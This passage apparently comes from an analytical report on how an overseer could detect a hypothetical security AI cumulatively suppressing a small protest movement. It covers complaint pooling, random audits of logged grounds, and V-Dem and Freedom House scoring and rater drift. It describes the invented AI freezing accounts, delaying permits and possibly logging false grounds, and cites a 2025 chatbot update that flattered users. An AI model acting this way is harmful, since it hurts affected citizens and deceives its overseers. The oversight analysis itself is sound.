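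Researchers could find these contradictions because the platforms had to report the same facts in two places. An overseer could likewise require a security AI's operators to publish yearly totals, then compare them with the log. Even if the two agreed, both could still be wrong. The EU database leaves out the moderated posts, as *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out, so an outsider cannot check whether a post removed for hate speech contained any.

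The same paper cites a finding that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, without giving more detailed reasons. The gap could reflect stricter moderation, different content or different reporting habits, and the database alone is not enough to determine which.

### What pooled complaints can reveal

People affected by the AI's actions may notice things the log doesn't record. One complaint about a frozen account proves little, since any system makes mistakes, but if complaints come disproportionately from one group, the overseer has a reason to investigate.

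Dai and colleagues test for this by comparing a group's share of complaints with its share of everyone who could have complained. Two things can make the first share larger than the second: the group may suffer more harm, or it may complain more readily about the same amount of harm. In symbols,

share of complaints / share of population = *RR* × *b*,

where *RR* is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and *b* is its number of complaints per actual harm divided by the average number. Suppose people from one region hold 4% of bank accounts but submit 7% of complaints. The ratio is 1.75. If the overseer is confident that they complain at most 1.25 times as readily as average, their rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

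The researchers run the betting test on many groups at once and update every stake when a new complaint arrives. The more groups they test, the larger a stake must be before they raise an alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group, the stake has to reach 29 / 0.1, or 290.

They first tried the method on real reports of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. They looked for any group that made up more than twice its expected share of reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation). The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they already knew to look at myocarditis.

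The other trial used about 183,000 mortgage applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. The table shows the average results for the betting test, which divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

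| Who was most likely to complain | Alarm if the ratio is above | Complaints before the first alarm | True rate of harm in the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 times average |
| Applicants with poor finances | 1.2 | 403 | 1.65 times average |
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |

The test found groups that actually suffered more harm, even when many complaints were unfounded. But raising the alarm level from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test about 26 times slower. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low level and raising it later, which is statistically valid with this method.

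The protest movement in the invented example would be harder to protect. The overseer has to define the groups in advance, and no public record shows who belongs to the movement. A small movement might also submit too few complaints. In the researchers' version of the test, one complaint can at most double a group's stake, so with 29 groups, even a tiny movement would have to submit at least nine complaints before the test could flag it.

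Under-reporting is a more serious weakness. If a group suffers twice the average rate of harm but complains half as readily, the ratio is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its treatment looks fair. If it suffers three times the average rate and complains a quarter as readily, the ratio is 0.75, and the group seems better off than average. People who fear the security AI have good reason not to give their names to a complaints office, and people who don't know they are on a watchlist can't complain about it. But an organised campaign could cause a false alarm by encouraging one group to complain much more.

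The overseer can measure this problem directly for acts that the log records. If the log shows that 200 account holders in one region had their accounts frozen and only 10 complained, while 60 of 200 complained elsewhere, the first region's low complaint rate is itself a warning sign.

Complaints are most useful for detecting harms that nobody expected. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. The company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use the episode in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for a formal system that pools individual complaints about an AI system, because social media mainly reveals problems that affect many people and make entertaining posts. They knew of no such public system in mainstream use.

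### Checking whether the recorded grounds are true

All of these tests can fail if the log is false. Random case review checks for this: the overseer picks acts by lottery and compares the recorded grounds for each with independent evidence.

Researchers at the City University of New York studied police stops in *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), using random samples of encounters that body-worn cameras had recorded over two months in 2022. Retired judges compared the videos with the officers' reports, and a finding counted only if at least two judges agreed.

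The judges found that officers had lacked reasonable suspicion in 117 of 1,178 reported stops, but the officers' supervisors had identified only 11. In encounters that police had recorded as stops, officers had filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped. The judges found about the same share of reported and unreported stops constitutional, so the missing reports mainly hid how many stops there were.

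The judges also looked at encounters that officers had labelled as something less than a stop, and found that police had stopped somebody in 3% of them. Police recorded about 200,000 such encounters in the two months, which implies that about 6,000 involved an unreported stop. The underreporting has continued, with almost 10,000 stops unreported in 2025, according to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026).

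A useful sample can be small. If 5% of a security AI's recorded grounds are false, a random sample of 60 acts has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^60). The overseer needs a larger sample to estimate the rate. If 20 of 200 sampled acts have false grounds, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%.

A simple random sample may contain too few people from a small group. The New York study's sample included too few people of other races to show whether black and Hispanic people were more likely to suffer an unconstitutional stop than others in similar situations. The overseer can draw extra cases from small groups, but must then weight the results by each group's share of the log. Suppose it reviews 50 freezes and 50 watchlist entries, and finds false grounds for 2% of the freezes and 20% of the entries. If the full log contains 9,000 freezes and 1,000 watchlist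 entries, the estimated overall rate is 3.8%, compared with 11% if the results are left unweighted.

The random sample also has to be drawn from all of the AI's actions. New York's police department samples reports from each of its commands, but for three years its auditors did not check stops by one citywide team. According to The Fulcrum, the monitor said her own figures for this team's compliance were therefore probably too high. If the overseer of a security AI samples cases from the full log rather than from a list of departments, a reorganisation cannot remove a unit from the audit.

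Reviewers need evidence that does not come from the AI. For an account freeze, they could get the payment records from the bank and check whether the payments resembled terrorist financing. For a permit delay, they could visit the square and see whether the safety risk existed. The overseer should draw the sample of cases for review only after the AI has acted, so that the AI cannot take more care with those cases.

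The AI's actions can add up to suppression even when the grounds for each one are true, so the overseer should also pick people at random and review everything the AI has done to each of them.

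## Reading V-Dem and Freedom House scores

All of these checks start from what the AI did. To find out whether the country is becoming less free, an overseer can also consult the liberty indices of V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy. Neither relies on the AI or its operators. Both published their results for 2025 in March 2026.

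### How V-Dem makes a score

V-Dem asks people who know a country about things that can't be looked up, such as how free its journalists are. The project aims for at least five experts on each question about each country, at least three of whom should normally be citizens or permanent residents (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, *V-Dem Methodology v16*, 2026). About 70% of the experts work at universities. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because some governments might punish them.

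Most questions have a short list of ranked answers. On political killings, for example, an expert chooses a number from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically) to 4 (it never does). The answers in between, such as "mostly respected", are open to interpretation, so two experts who agree about the facts may still choose different numbers.

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe the statistical model that adjusts for this. It assumes that each freedom has a true value *z* on a continuous scale, which every expert perceives with some error. Experts differ in the cut-offs they use between one answer and the next, and in the typical size of their errors, σ. The chance that an expert gives a particular answer is

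*F*((upper cut-off − *z*) / σ) − *F*((lower cut-off − *z*) / σ),

where *F* is a cumulative probability function, such as that of the normal distribution.

Suppose the true value is 1.2 and two invented experts, Anna and Ben, both have a σ of 0.5. Anna answers 4 whenever she perceives a value above 1.0, while Ben answers 4 only when he perceives one above 1.5. Anna then has about a 66% chance of answering 4, and Ben about 27%.

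To tell whether Ben is stricter than Anna, V-Dem needs cases that both have rated, but most experts know only one country well. It therefore asks them to rate vignettes, short descriptions of hypothetical cases that contain all the facts needed for an answer. If Ben consistently gives the same vignettes lower marks than Anna, the model estimates higher cut-offs for him. About 12% of the experts have also rated at least one other real country over many years, which helps in the same way. The model gives less weight to experts whose answers seem unreliable.

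The result is a best estimate with an interval around it. According to the model, the true value has a 68% chance of lying inside that interval. V-Dem then combines the estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its best-known one, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines an electoral democracy index *E* with a liberal component *L*:

0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*.

The liberal component averages three scores: how well the courts constrain the government, how well parliament does, and how far people enjoy individual liberties and equality before the law. In 2025 the United States had an *E* of 0.74 and an *L* of 0.75. The formula gives 0.575. V-Dem's published score, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.57.

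### V-Dem's questions about civil liberties

V-Dem's separate civil liberties index is closer to what the overseer of a security AI needs. It has three parts:

- Physical violence: freedom from torture and from political killings.
- Political liberties: freedom of discussion, of the media, and of academic and cultural expression, and the freedom to run political parties and civil society organisations.
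- Private liberties: freedom of movement and religion, property rights, and freedom from forced labour.

The political part includes a question on media self-censorship. Experts rate how much journalists censor themselves on subjects the government considers politically sensitive, using four answers that range from complete self-censorship to little or none. The question covers only journalists, so the supporters who stopped donating to the invented movement would not affect the score. The question on whether men and women can openly discuss politics, at home and in public, is closer to their situation.

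V-Dem measures digital monitoring in a different survey, which asks how much of the political content on social media the government watches. The five answers range from virtually all to almost none. Neither this question nor V-Dem's question about freedom of peaceful assembly is part of the civil liberties index. An overseer who followed only the index could miss the effect of permit delays, so it is better to read the scores for individual questions as well.

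### How Freedom House makes a score

Freedom House (2026) scores each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Ten are about political rights, worth up to 40 points in total, and 15 are about civil liberties, worth up to 60. The civil liberties questions cover expression and belief (four), association (three), the rule of law (four) and personal autonomy (four).

Several of these questions fit the invented AI well. Under the guidance, analysts scoring freedom of assembly consider whether permission to demonstrate is particularly cumbersome or time-consuming to get. When scoring freedom for non-governmental organisations, they consider whether people face obstacles to raising money for civic activism.

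For Freedom House's 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted reports and scores for 195 countries and 13 territories. They defended their proposals at regional review meetings with staff and expert advisers. The group tries to reach a consensus, and the staff make the final decision. Unlike V-Dem, Freedom House publishes no uncertainty intervals.

The analysts start from the previous year's score. They typically change it only if a real-world development during the year, such as a crackdown on the media, justifies it. Without such an event, they register gradual changes only "occasionally".

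This rule makes scores more stable, since a new analyst cannot lower one merely by being stricter than the last. But it also means that each year is compared only with the year before, so a gradual decline can go unrecorded. Suppose freedom of assembly slips by a quarter of a point every year. If no single year's events seem to justify a drop from 4 to 3, then after four years the country may have lost a full point of freedom and still score 4. Cumulative suppression produces few notable events, so the rule is likely to delay its detection, though analysts can choose to make an exception.

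### The 2026 results

Freedom House and V-Dem both found that more countries were getting worse than better. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) counted 54 countries whose scores fell and 35 whose scores rose, in the 20th consecutive year of global decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which presents V-Dem's results, counted 44 countries in a sustained decline and 18 in a sustained improvement. Media self-censorship had become substantially worse in 39 countries over ten years.

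How bad the decline in democracy looks depends on how countries are averaged. Nord and colleagues mostly weight countries by population, and conclude that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of its conclusions overstated. If every country counts equally, the average Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. That year, 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

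Overseers who look only at one year's change could miss a sustained decline. Although 44 countries were in sustained decline, at most four changed enough in 2025 for that year's change to be distinguishable from noise.

The United States was one of the exceptions.

| | V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index | Freedom House's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 |
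| Fall | 24% | 3.6% |
| Category | From liberal democracy to electoral democracy | Free in both years |

V-Dem and Freedom House broadly agree on what went wrong. Freedom House blames gridlock in Congress and a more dominant president, pressure on free expression, and weaker safeguards against corruption. It describes a "multiyear rise" in threats and reprisals for political speech, so this is one case where a gradual change did affect a score. V-Dem's score for how well Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. Between 2023 and 2025, its score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73, and its score for individual liberties and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

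V-Dem and Freedom House calculate their scores differently, so their percentage declines aren't directly comparable, even though V-Dem's is almost seven times as large. V-Dem partly multiplies its component scores, so simultaneous losses reinforce one another. If *E* and *L* both fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the Liberal Democracy Index falls from 0.82 to 0.66. Freedom House adds its points, so a one-point drop on each of three questions lowers a country's total by three points. V-Dem also gives more weight to Congress, whose power to constrain the president makes up a third of the liberal component. Freedom House treats the executive's dominance over the legislature as one of several considerations under a single question.

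The longer trends also differ in timing. Freedom House's score for the United States has fallen by 12 points since 2005, and only a quarter of that fall came in 2025. V-Dem's index for the country was 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term, and almost two thirds of the fall since then came in 2025.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, but they also disagree. Nord and colleagues found the largest one-year drop in the United States and the second largest in Vanuatu. On Freedom House's scale, seven countries lost more points than the United States did, and Vanuatu lost fewer than three. Guinea-Bissau lost the most, eight points, after a coup in November. V-Dem's yearly figures weight each rating by the number of days it applied, so a coup late in the year has little effect on that year's score, which may explain part of the disagreement.

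V-Dem and Freedom House used different methods and both found a decline in the same year for similar reasons, which gives an overseer some evidence that the decline is real. This evidence is weaker than two fully independent measurements would provide, because both groups probably read much of the same news and research.

### What they could register in the invented country

Neither index would be likely to register the suppression of one small movement, even though both ask about the right freedoms.

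| What happened | Closest Freedom House questions | Closest V-Dem questions |
|---|---|---|
| Account freezes | Non-governmental organisations; property | Repression of civil society organisations; property rights |
| Permit delays | Freedom of assembly | Freedom of peaceful assembly |
| Watchlist entries | Freedom of movement; expressing views without fear of surveillance | Freedom of movement |
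| Supporters stopped donating | Expressing views without fear of retribution | Freedom of discussion |

The main obstacle to detecting suppression with these scores is that both indices describe whole countries. An expert could reasonably give a country top marks for freedom of assembly if everyone outside the suppressed movement can still march.

Both scores would also be published late. If the eight months of restrictions ran from March to October, the first scores to cover them would come out the following March, a year after the first freeze and about five months after the movement gave up. Averaging over the year could also shrink the change. If V-Dem's experts dated a drop of 0.3 from 1 September, the lower value would apply to 122 days, and the year's score would fall by only 0.1.

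Freedom House's scores change in whole points. If its analysts took one point off a country's score for assembly, one for non-governmental organisations and one for personal expression, the country would lose three points, as many as the United States lost in 2025. But if each freedom had declined by only half a point, the analysts might well take off nothing.

V-Dem's experts also choose whole numbers, but because their cut-offs differ, a gradual decline can change their answers one at a time. If the true value in the earlier example slips from 1.2 to 1.0, Anna's chance of answering 4 falls from 66% to 50%, and Ben's from 27% to 16%. This should make V-Dem better at detecting small changes than a panel that has to agree on a full point. But Pemstein and colleagues note that experts tend to judge whole periods at once instead of each year separately. The website where they enter their answers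 lets them drag one answer across many years. An expert who does this will miss a slow decline, however well the model handles the answers.

#### Uncertainty and V-Dem's test for a decline

The uncertainty intervals are wide compared with a slow decline. The American score of 0.57 has a standard deviation of 0.054, which puts the 68% interval at roughly 0.52 to 0.62. With that much uncertainty, a score has to fall by more than 0.1 before the old and new intervals stop overlapping, which takes over a decade at 0.01 a year. But checking for overlap is a conservative test, because an expert who is too harsh one year is probably too harsh the next, and much of that error cancels out when the overseer compares the two years.

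V-Dem identifies an episode of decline by adding up annual falls over several years. Nord and colleagues look for annual falls of more than 0.01 in the electoral democracy index that total more than 0.1. They put a country on a watchlist once it has lost at least 0.075, and treat a total change below 0.05 as noise.

| Fall each year | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | The total passes 0.1 in the fourth year |
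| 0.015 | The total passes 0.1 in the seventh year |
| 0.009 | No episode ever starts, though the country loses 0.18 in 20 years |

The rule catches slow declines much better than a year-to-year comparison does, but it still misses declines that stay below the minimum annual change.

The choice of index can also make harm to one freedom harder to detect, because the electoral democracy index combines five scores. Half of the index is their weighted average, in which clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression count for a quarter each, and suffrage and elected officials for an eighth each. The other half is the product of all five. Suppose the invented country scores 1 for suffrage and elected officials, 0.95 for clean elections and expression, and 0.90 for association, which gives an index of 0.88. If the security AI harmed only freedom of association, that score would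 have to fall below about 0.73 for the index to lose 0.1. In the United States, the score for freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 in 2025.

#### When past scores change

V-Dem recruits more experts each year and recalculates the scores for every past year. An overseer comparing two years should therefore take both scores from the same edition. If the 2024 figure comes from the 2025 edition and the 2025 figure from the 2026 edition, the difference may be partly due to the recalculation.

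A baseline that seemed fixed can change, even within one edition. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on V-Dem's list of declining countries in 2025, but in the 2026 edition they were just below the threshold. The overseer should keep every edition and, if a recalculation cancels an alarm, find out what changed before dismissing it.

Recalculation can also reveal a decline that nobody noticed at the time. Once the losses add up to more than 0.1, V-Dem dates the episode back to the year it began. This helps establish what happened, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

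### What else could move the scores

A score may fall after the security AI starts work for reasons unrelated to the AI. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index falls if the courts lose their independence or parliament stops questioning ministers. Freedom House scores the freedom people actually have, whoever restricts it, so armed groups and criminal gangs can lower a score too. New laws, a war or a change of government can affect either index.

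V-Dem's experts reassess election-specific questions only in election years, so the American answers to those questions for 2025 still reflect the 2024 election. If the invented country held a badly run election in the AI's first year, the index could drop sharply for that reason alone. The scores may also move because the raters changed their standards or a government tried to influence them.

A security AI could even raise some scores. One of Freedom House's questions covers protection from physical force, war and insurgency. If the AI stopped a series of attacks, the country might gain a point on that question and lose one on freedom of assembly, leaving the total unchanged. This is another reason for the overseer to track the score for each question.

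### Event data and local data

Event data are records of individual incidents, such as protests, arrests and bans, usually with a date and place. The organisation ACLED, for example, collects reports of protests and political violence around the world and updates its data weekly. With similar data for the invented country, an overseer could see within weeks that marches against the mining law had stopped while other groups were still marching.

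Protest counts are easy to misread because repression sometimes provokes more protest. On 18 October 2025, about 7 million people joined some 2,700 "No Kings" rallies against President Trump, in a year when both indices recorded a loss of freedom in the United States. Protests can also decline because a movement got what it wanted. The counts also miss marches that never took place, which is another reason to publish the number of permit applications.

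Someone also has to decide which events belong on the list. The Trump Action Tracker, led by University College London professor Christina Pagel, collects actions and statements by the Trump administration that resemble those of authoritarian regimes. Nord and colleagues cite its total of 2,651, including 689 that suppress dissent. A presidential threat and a signed order each add one to the total. Because the tracker covers only one administration, the total can't show whether earlier presidents did fewer of these things. The list is more useful for finding specific cases to investigate.

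Local data help when suppression affects only part of a country. Both indices score some territories separately. V-Dem, for instance, gives Hong Kong 0.14 and China 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index. But Freedom House mainly chooses territories that have their own government or where there is pressure for autonomy or independence, so an ordinary mining region would not qualify. V-Dem also asks its experts whether respect for civil liberties varies between areas of a country, and their answers could show that a problem exists somewhere.

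The overseer would have to collect scores for each region itself, and it could borrow V-Dem's method. Five local experts in each region could answer the same few questions every three months, and rate the same vignettes so that the overseer could compare their standards. The questions could be much narrower than those in a global index, such as whether a group that opposes a government policy can get a permit in time to march before parliament votes.

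## Checking whether expert raters have changed their standards

An overseer can compare scores like these over time only if the experts keep to the same standards. In the earlier example, the invented expert Anna became less likely to answer 4 when the true value fell from 1.2 to 1.0. The same would happen if the country stayed the same and she raised her cut-off from 1.0 to 1.2. And if the true value fell to 1.0 while she lowered her cut-off to 0.8, her chance of answering 4 would stay the same, so her answers would hide the decline.

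V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged that assumption in 2024.

### Little and Meng's argument

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng compared expert ratings with facts that need little judgement, such as whether a ruling party lost an election. The average V-Dem and Freedom House scores had fallen modestly over about a decade, but most of the facts showed no decline. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, tried to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments were jailing more journalists, but fewer journalists were being murdered.

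Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap. Raters may have become harsher, perhaps because heavy news coverage of threats to democracy led them to see more such threats. The change in the average score would then be the real change plus the change in the raters' shared bias. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods, which experts notice and simple counts miss. They accepted that both could be true, but thought that bias probably explained at least part of the gap. They argued that if leaders had become better at quietly undermining democracy, those leaders should be winning more elections, and they are not.

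The second explanation matters more to the overseer of a security AI, because simple counts easily miss permitted acts. In the invented example, nobody jailed a journalist, banned a party or cancelled an election, so Little and Meng's indicators would probably not have changed. Their argument about elections doesn't help either. A president who weakens the press usually wants to stay in office, so success should show up in election results. The invented AI is trying to prevent terrorism, and it could stop a movement from marching against a mining law without winning the government any votes.

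Little and Meng focused on elections partly because other parts of democracy are harder to measure objectively. They say that most of their indicators leave out civil liberties, and in a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they conceded that more data on civil liberties might have shown a substantial decline. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that elections have become much less competitive worldwide, but it is little help in judging whether freedom of assembly has declined.

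### Tests for bias

Members of the V-Dem project responded with several tests. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues reasoned that general pessimism among raters should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral democracy index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and showed no significant change in over 100. In the countries that declined, scores for censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while scores for matters such as vote buying fell least often. This pattern would be expected if leaders had turned to subtler methods, but raters could also have become harsher mainly on questions that leave more room for judgement.

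Another test relied on V-Dem's experts being able to revise their old answers. If they had come to think their earlier ratings too generous, some should have lowered them. Fewer than 1.4% changed any of the relevant scores in 2019 or later, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic. This is weak evidence that standards stayed the same, because experts could judge new years more harshly without revising their old answers, which would create the false decline that Little and Meng suspect. Knutsen and colleagues admit that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably could not correct for it.

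Knutsen and colleagues also objected that "objective" data contain hidden judgements. In one election database that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% on one question. Little and Meng's combined index gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017. It used only four indicators for China, all easy to satisfy, such as whether the constitution limited the leader's terms. Little and Meng replied that the index summarises global trends and should not be used to score individual countries. But missing data can distort a global trend too, and Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more often missing for countries whose V-Dem scores were falling.

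An overseer's own counts would involve similar judgements. Even to count "permits refused", somebody has to decide whether a delay that lasts until after the vote is a refusal.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict how experts would have rated countries under their old standards. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict each country's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 from 26 facts, such as parties' vote shares. They used only training data from before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic decline. They then compared the predictions for later years with the experts' actual ratings.

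| Year | V-Dem electoral index, actual | V-Dem, predicted | Freedom House, actual | Freedom House, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The gap for V-Dem never exceeded 0.048, while the gap for Freedom House reached 0.115 and grew mainly after 2005. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and increased its number of analysts from 14 to 23, so the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that Freedom House's scores are probably not a reliable guide to changes over time.

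Their method tests whether ratings are consistent, not whether they are correct. A gap appears if raters become harsher, but also if they correctly notice restrictions that the 26 facts don't capture. Most of those facts concern elections. Weitzel and colleagues argue that a serious loss of press freedom should eventually affect election results, but this argument has the same weakness as Little and Meng's when the target is one small movement.

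In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a third group, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, looked for bias among political scientists at American universities. In 2023, 544 of them answered questions about V-Dem in a survey by Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy. The researchers report that those V-Dem had invited to be raters gave 12 of 13 countries higher average scores than the others did, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. From 2017 to 2023, experts also rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did on a 100-point scale.

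These results suggest that V-Dem does not recruit unusually gloomy people. But the surveys began only in 2017, after the suspected bias would have started, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys might not detect a shift across the whole profession. Little and Meng likewise pointed out that none of the replies directly tested for a change in standards that experts share.

### The 2025 experiment

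In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (August 2025), V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues ran an experiment to test one part of Little and Meng's argument, that pessimism about the world makes experts more pessimistic about the country they rate. They added a short optional survey to V-Dem's 2024 questionnaire. Of the 1,681 experts, 334 (about 20%) completed the survey, and 88% of those thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade.

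The experts answered one question about global democracy and two about how democracy and restaurant quality had changed in their own country over ten years. The researchers included restaurants because the state of world democracy should not affect them. About half the experts, chosen at random, saw the global question first, and the others saw it last. In the table, 0 means that everyone reported a substantial decline and 1 that everyone reported a substantial improvement.

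| Trend in the expert's own country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.02 |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

The difference for restaurants was statistically significant, but the one for democracy could easily be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their views of the world separate from their judgements about democracy in their own country. The evidence is too weak to show this, because the two effects differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the question order may have influenced both answers equally.

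The experiment also could not rule out a modest effect on views of democracy. The interval includes a drop of 0.11, nearly half the distance between adjacent answers. With 334 experts, the researchers had an 87% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.10, but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The prompt may also have been too weak, as Meng warned them, because these experts learn nothing new from a question about global democracy.

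The experts were giving general impressions, not V-Dem ratings, so the researchers also looked at how each expert's scores for a country had changed between 2012 and 2023. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world tended to have more negative changes in their scores, but the link was stronger for pessimism about the country itself. On the questions in the Liberal Democracy Index, the gap in score changes between the most pessimistic and most optimistic experts was 9% of the scale for views of the world and 16% for views of their own country. This comparison was not an experiment, so it can't show what caused the ratings.

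Four fifths of the experts did not take part, and the authors belong to the project they were testing. Their precautions included registering their main analyses in advance and asking Little and Meng to comment on the design. They also found no clear evidence that experts on declining countries were more likely to take part. The experiment tested only whether a reminder of global trends changes experts' answers. Standards could drift for many other reasons, and could become more lenient or harsher.

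### Drift in both directions

The standards behind human rights reports may have become harsher. Researchers turn the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department into scores for abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, and those scores showed almost no improvement over 35 years. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments had improved, but monitors were looking harder and in more places for abuse, and classifying more acts as abuse. In 1999, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once called "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future.

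Fariss built a statistical model in which the cut-offs for scores based on these reports can change from year to year. He used records of events such as genocides and mass killings as a fixed baseline. Researchers correct these records when new facts emerge. The model showed that respect for human rights had improved. Two other political scientists, Cingranelli and Filippov, dispute both the improvement and the change in standards, and Fariss replied that they had little evidence. His result depends on the event records being consistent over time.

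Psychologists have produced drift in the laboratory. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when clear cases of threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer, people put more borderline cases in those categories. In the dot experiments, warning people of the change or paying them to be consistent did not remove the effect.

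If real threats become rare, a security AI's human reviewers may start to see harmless people as threatening and approve more freezes, which could add to the burden the AI imposes.

Raters of liberty could also become more lenient. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. If restrictions slowly become common, raters may similarly stop counting the milder ones. Pauly's fisheries scientists, who took depleted fish stocks as normal, may be a real-life parallel. Little and Meng think news coverage makes raters harsher, but slow suppression attracts little coverage, so the greater danger is probably that raters will get used to it.

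The evidence for this is thin, though. The researchers tested an increase only with dots, and judging colours for a few minutes is very different from rating a country once a year, as a specialist does. The direction of drift is also hard to predict. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of medical images, notes that people looking for rare targets usually become less willing to report one, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Telling people whether each answer was right can change the direction.

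### Checks an overseer can run

Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the dot experiments, said that awareness of the problem is not enough to prevent it and that institutions may need safeguards (Medical Xpress, 2018). One safeguard is to have current raters score old evidence without knowing its date. When the security AI starts work, the overseer compiles a file on the state of each freedom, and a panel scores it. Years later, the overseer removes the names and dates, mixes the old file with new ones and asks the current panel to score them all. This table shows two invented results on a scale from 0 to 4.

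| What happened to the raters | Original score for the old file | Current score for the new file | Current score for the old file | Change in freedom by today's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They became harsher | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| They grew used to restrictions | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

In the first case, changed standards account for three quarters of the apparent decline. In the second, the published score stayed the same, although freedom fell by 0.4.

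Specialists may recognise their own country even when names are removed, so the panel should include people from elsewhere. The old and new files also need the same format and level of detail. As Fariss points out, the State Department's report on Guatemala was much longer in 2001 than in 1981, and extra detail can make the same conditions look worse.

The overseer can also have experts rate the same reference cases every year and compare each expert's answers with their own past ones. V-Dem uses such cases, which it calls vignettes, to compare experts with one another. Some cases should describe gradual suppression, such as a movement that gets every permit it asks for, but always nine days late. Raters may remember their earlier answers, so the overseer needs several versions of each case.

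Vignettes and old files can reveal changes in how raters judge facts, but not whether raters are looking harder for them, because the raters are given all the facts. To check this, the overseer can compare the incidents raters mention with the action log. If raters mention twice as many account freezes as last year but the log shows the same number, they have probably become more attentive. They may have become less attentive if the number in the log has doubled and they mention no more than before.

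Little and Meng recommend asking experts more concrete questions, which should leave less room for standards to drift. "How many days did organisers wait for a permit?" is safer than "How free are people to protest?", though the narrow question misses people who never applied. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history. An overseer could also replace part of its panel each year and check whether the remaining raters score the same files more leniently than the new ones.

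Repeating V-Dem's experiment would be less practical than blind re-rating. The overseer would need about 1,060 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05, far more than most countries could supply. Blind re-rating should need fewer people because each rater scores both the old file and the new one, so a rater's general tendency to be strict or lenient largely cancels out.

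## Measuring self-censorship with surveys

Experts can judge how freely a country's journalists write, but they can't see a supporter decide not to donate. The overseer has to ask ordinary people whether they censor themselves, and people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to admit it to an interviewer. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people surveyed have stayed away from a lawful protest out of fear, and half of them deny it. Then 10% of people report staying away out of fear. If the number who stay away rises to 300 and two thirds of them deny it, the reported figure is still 10%, although self-censorship has grown by half.

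### Asking outright

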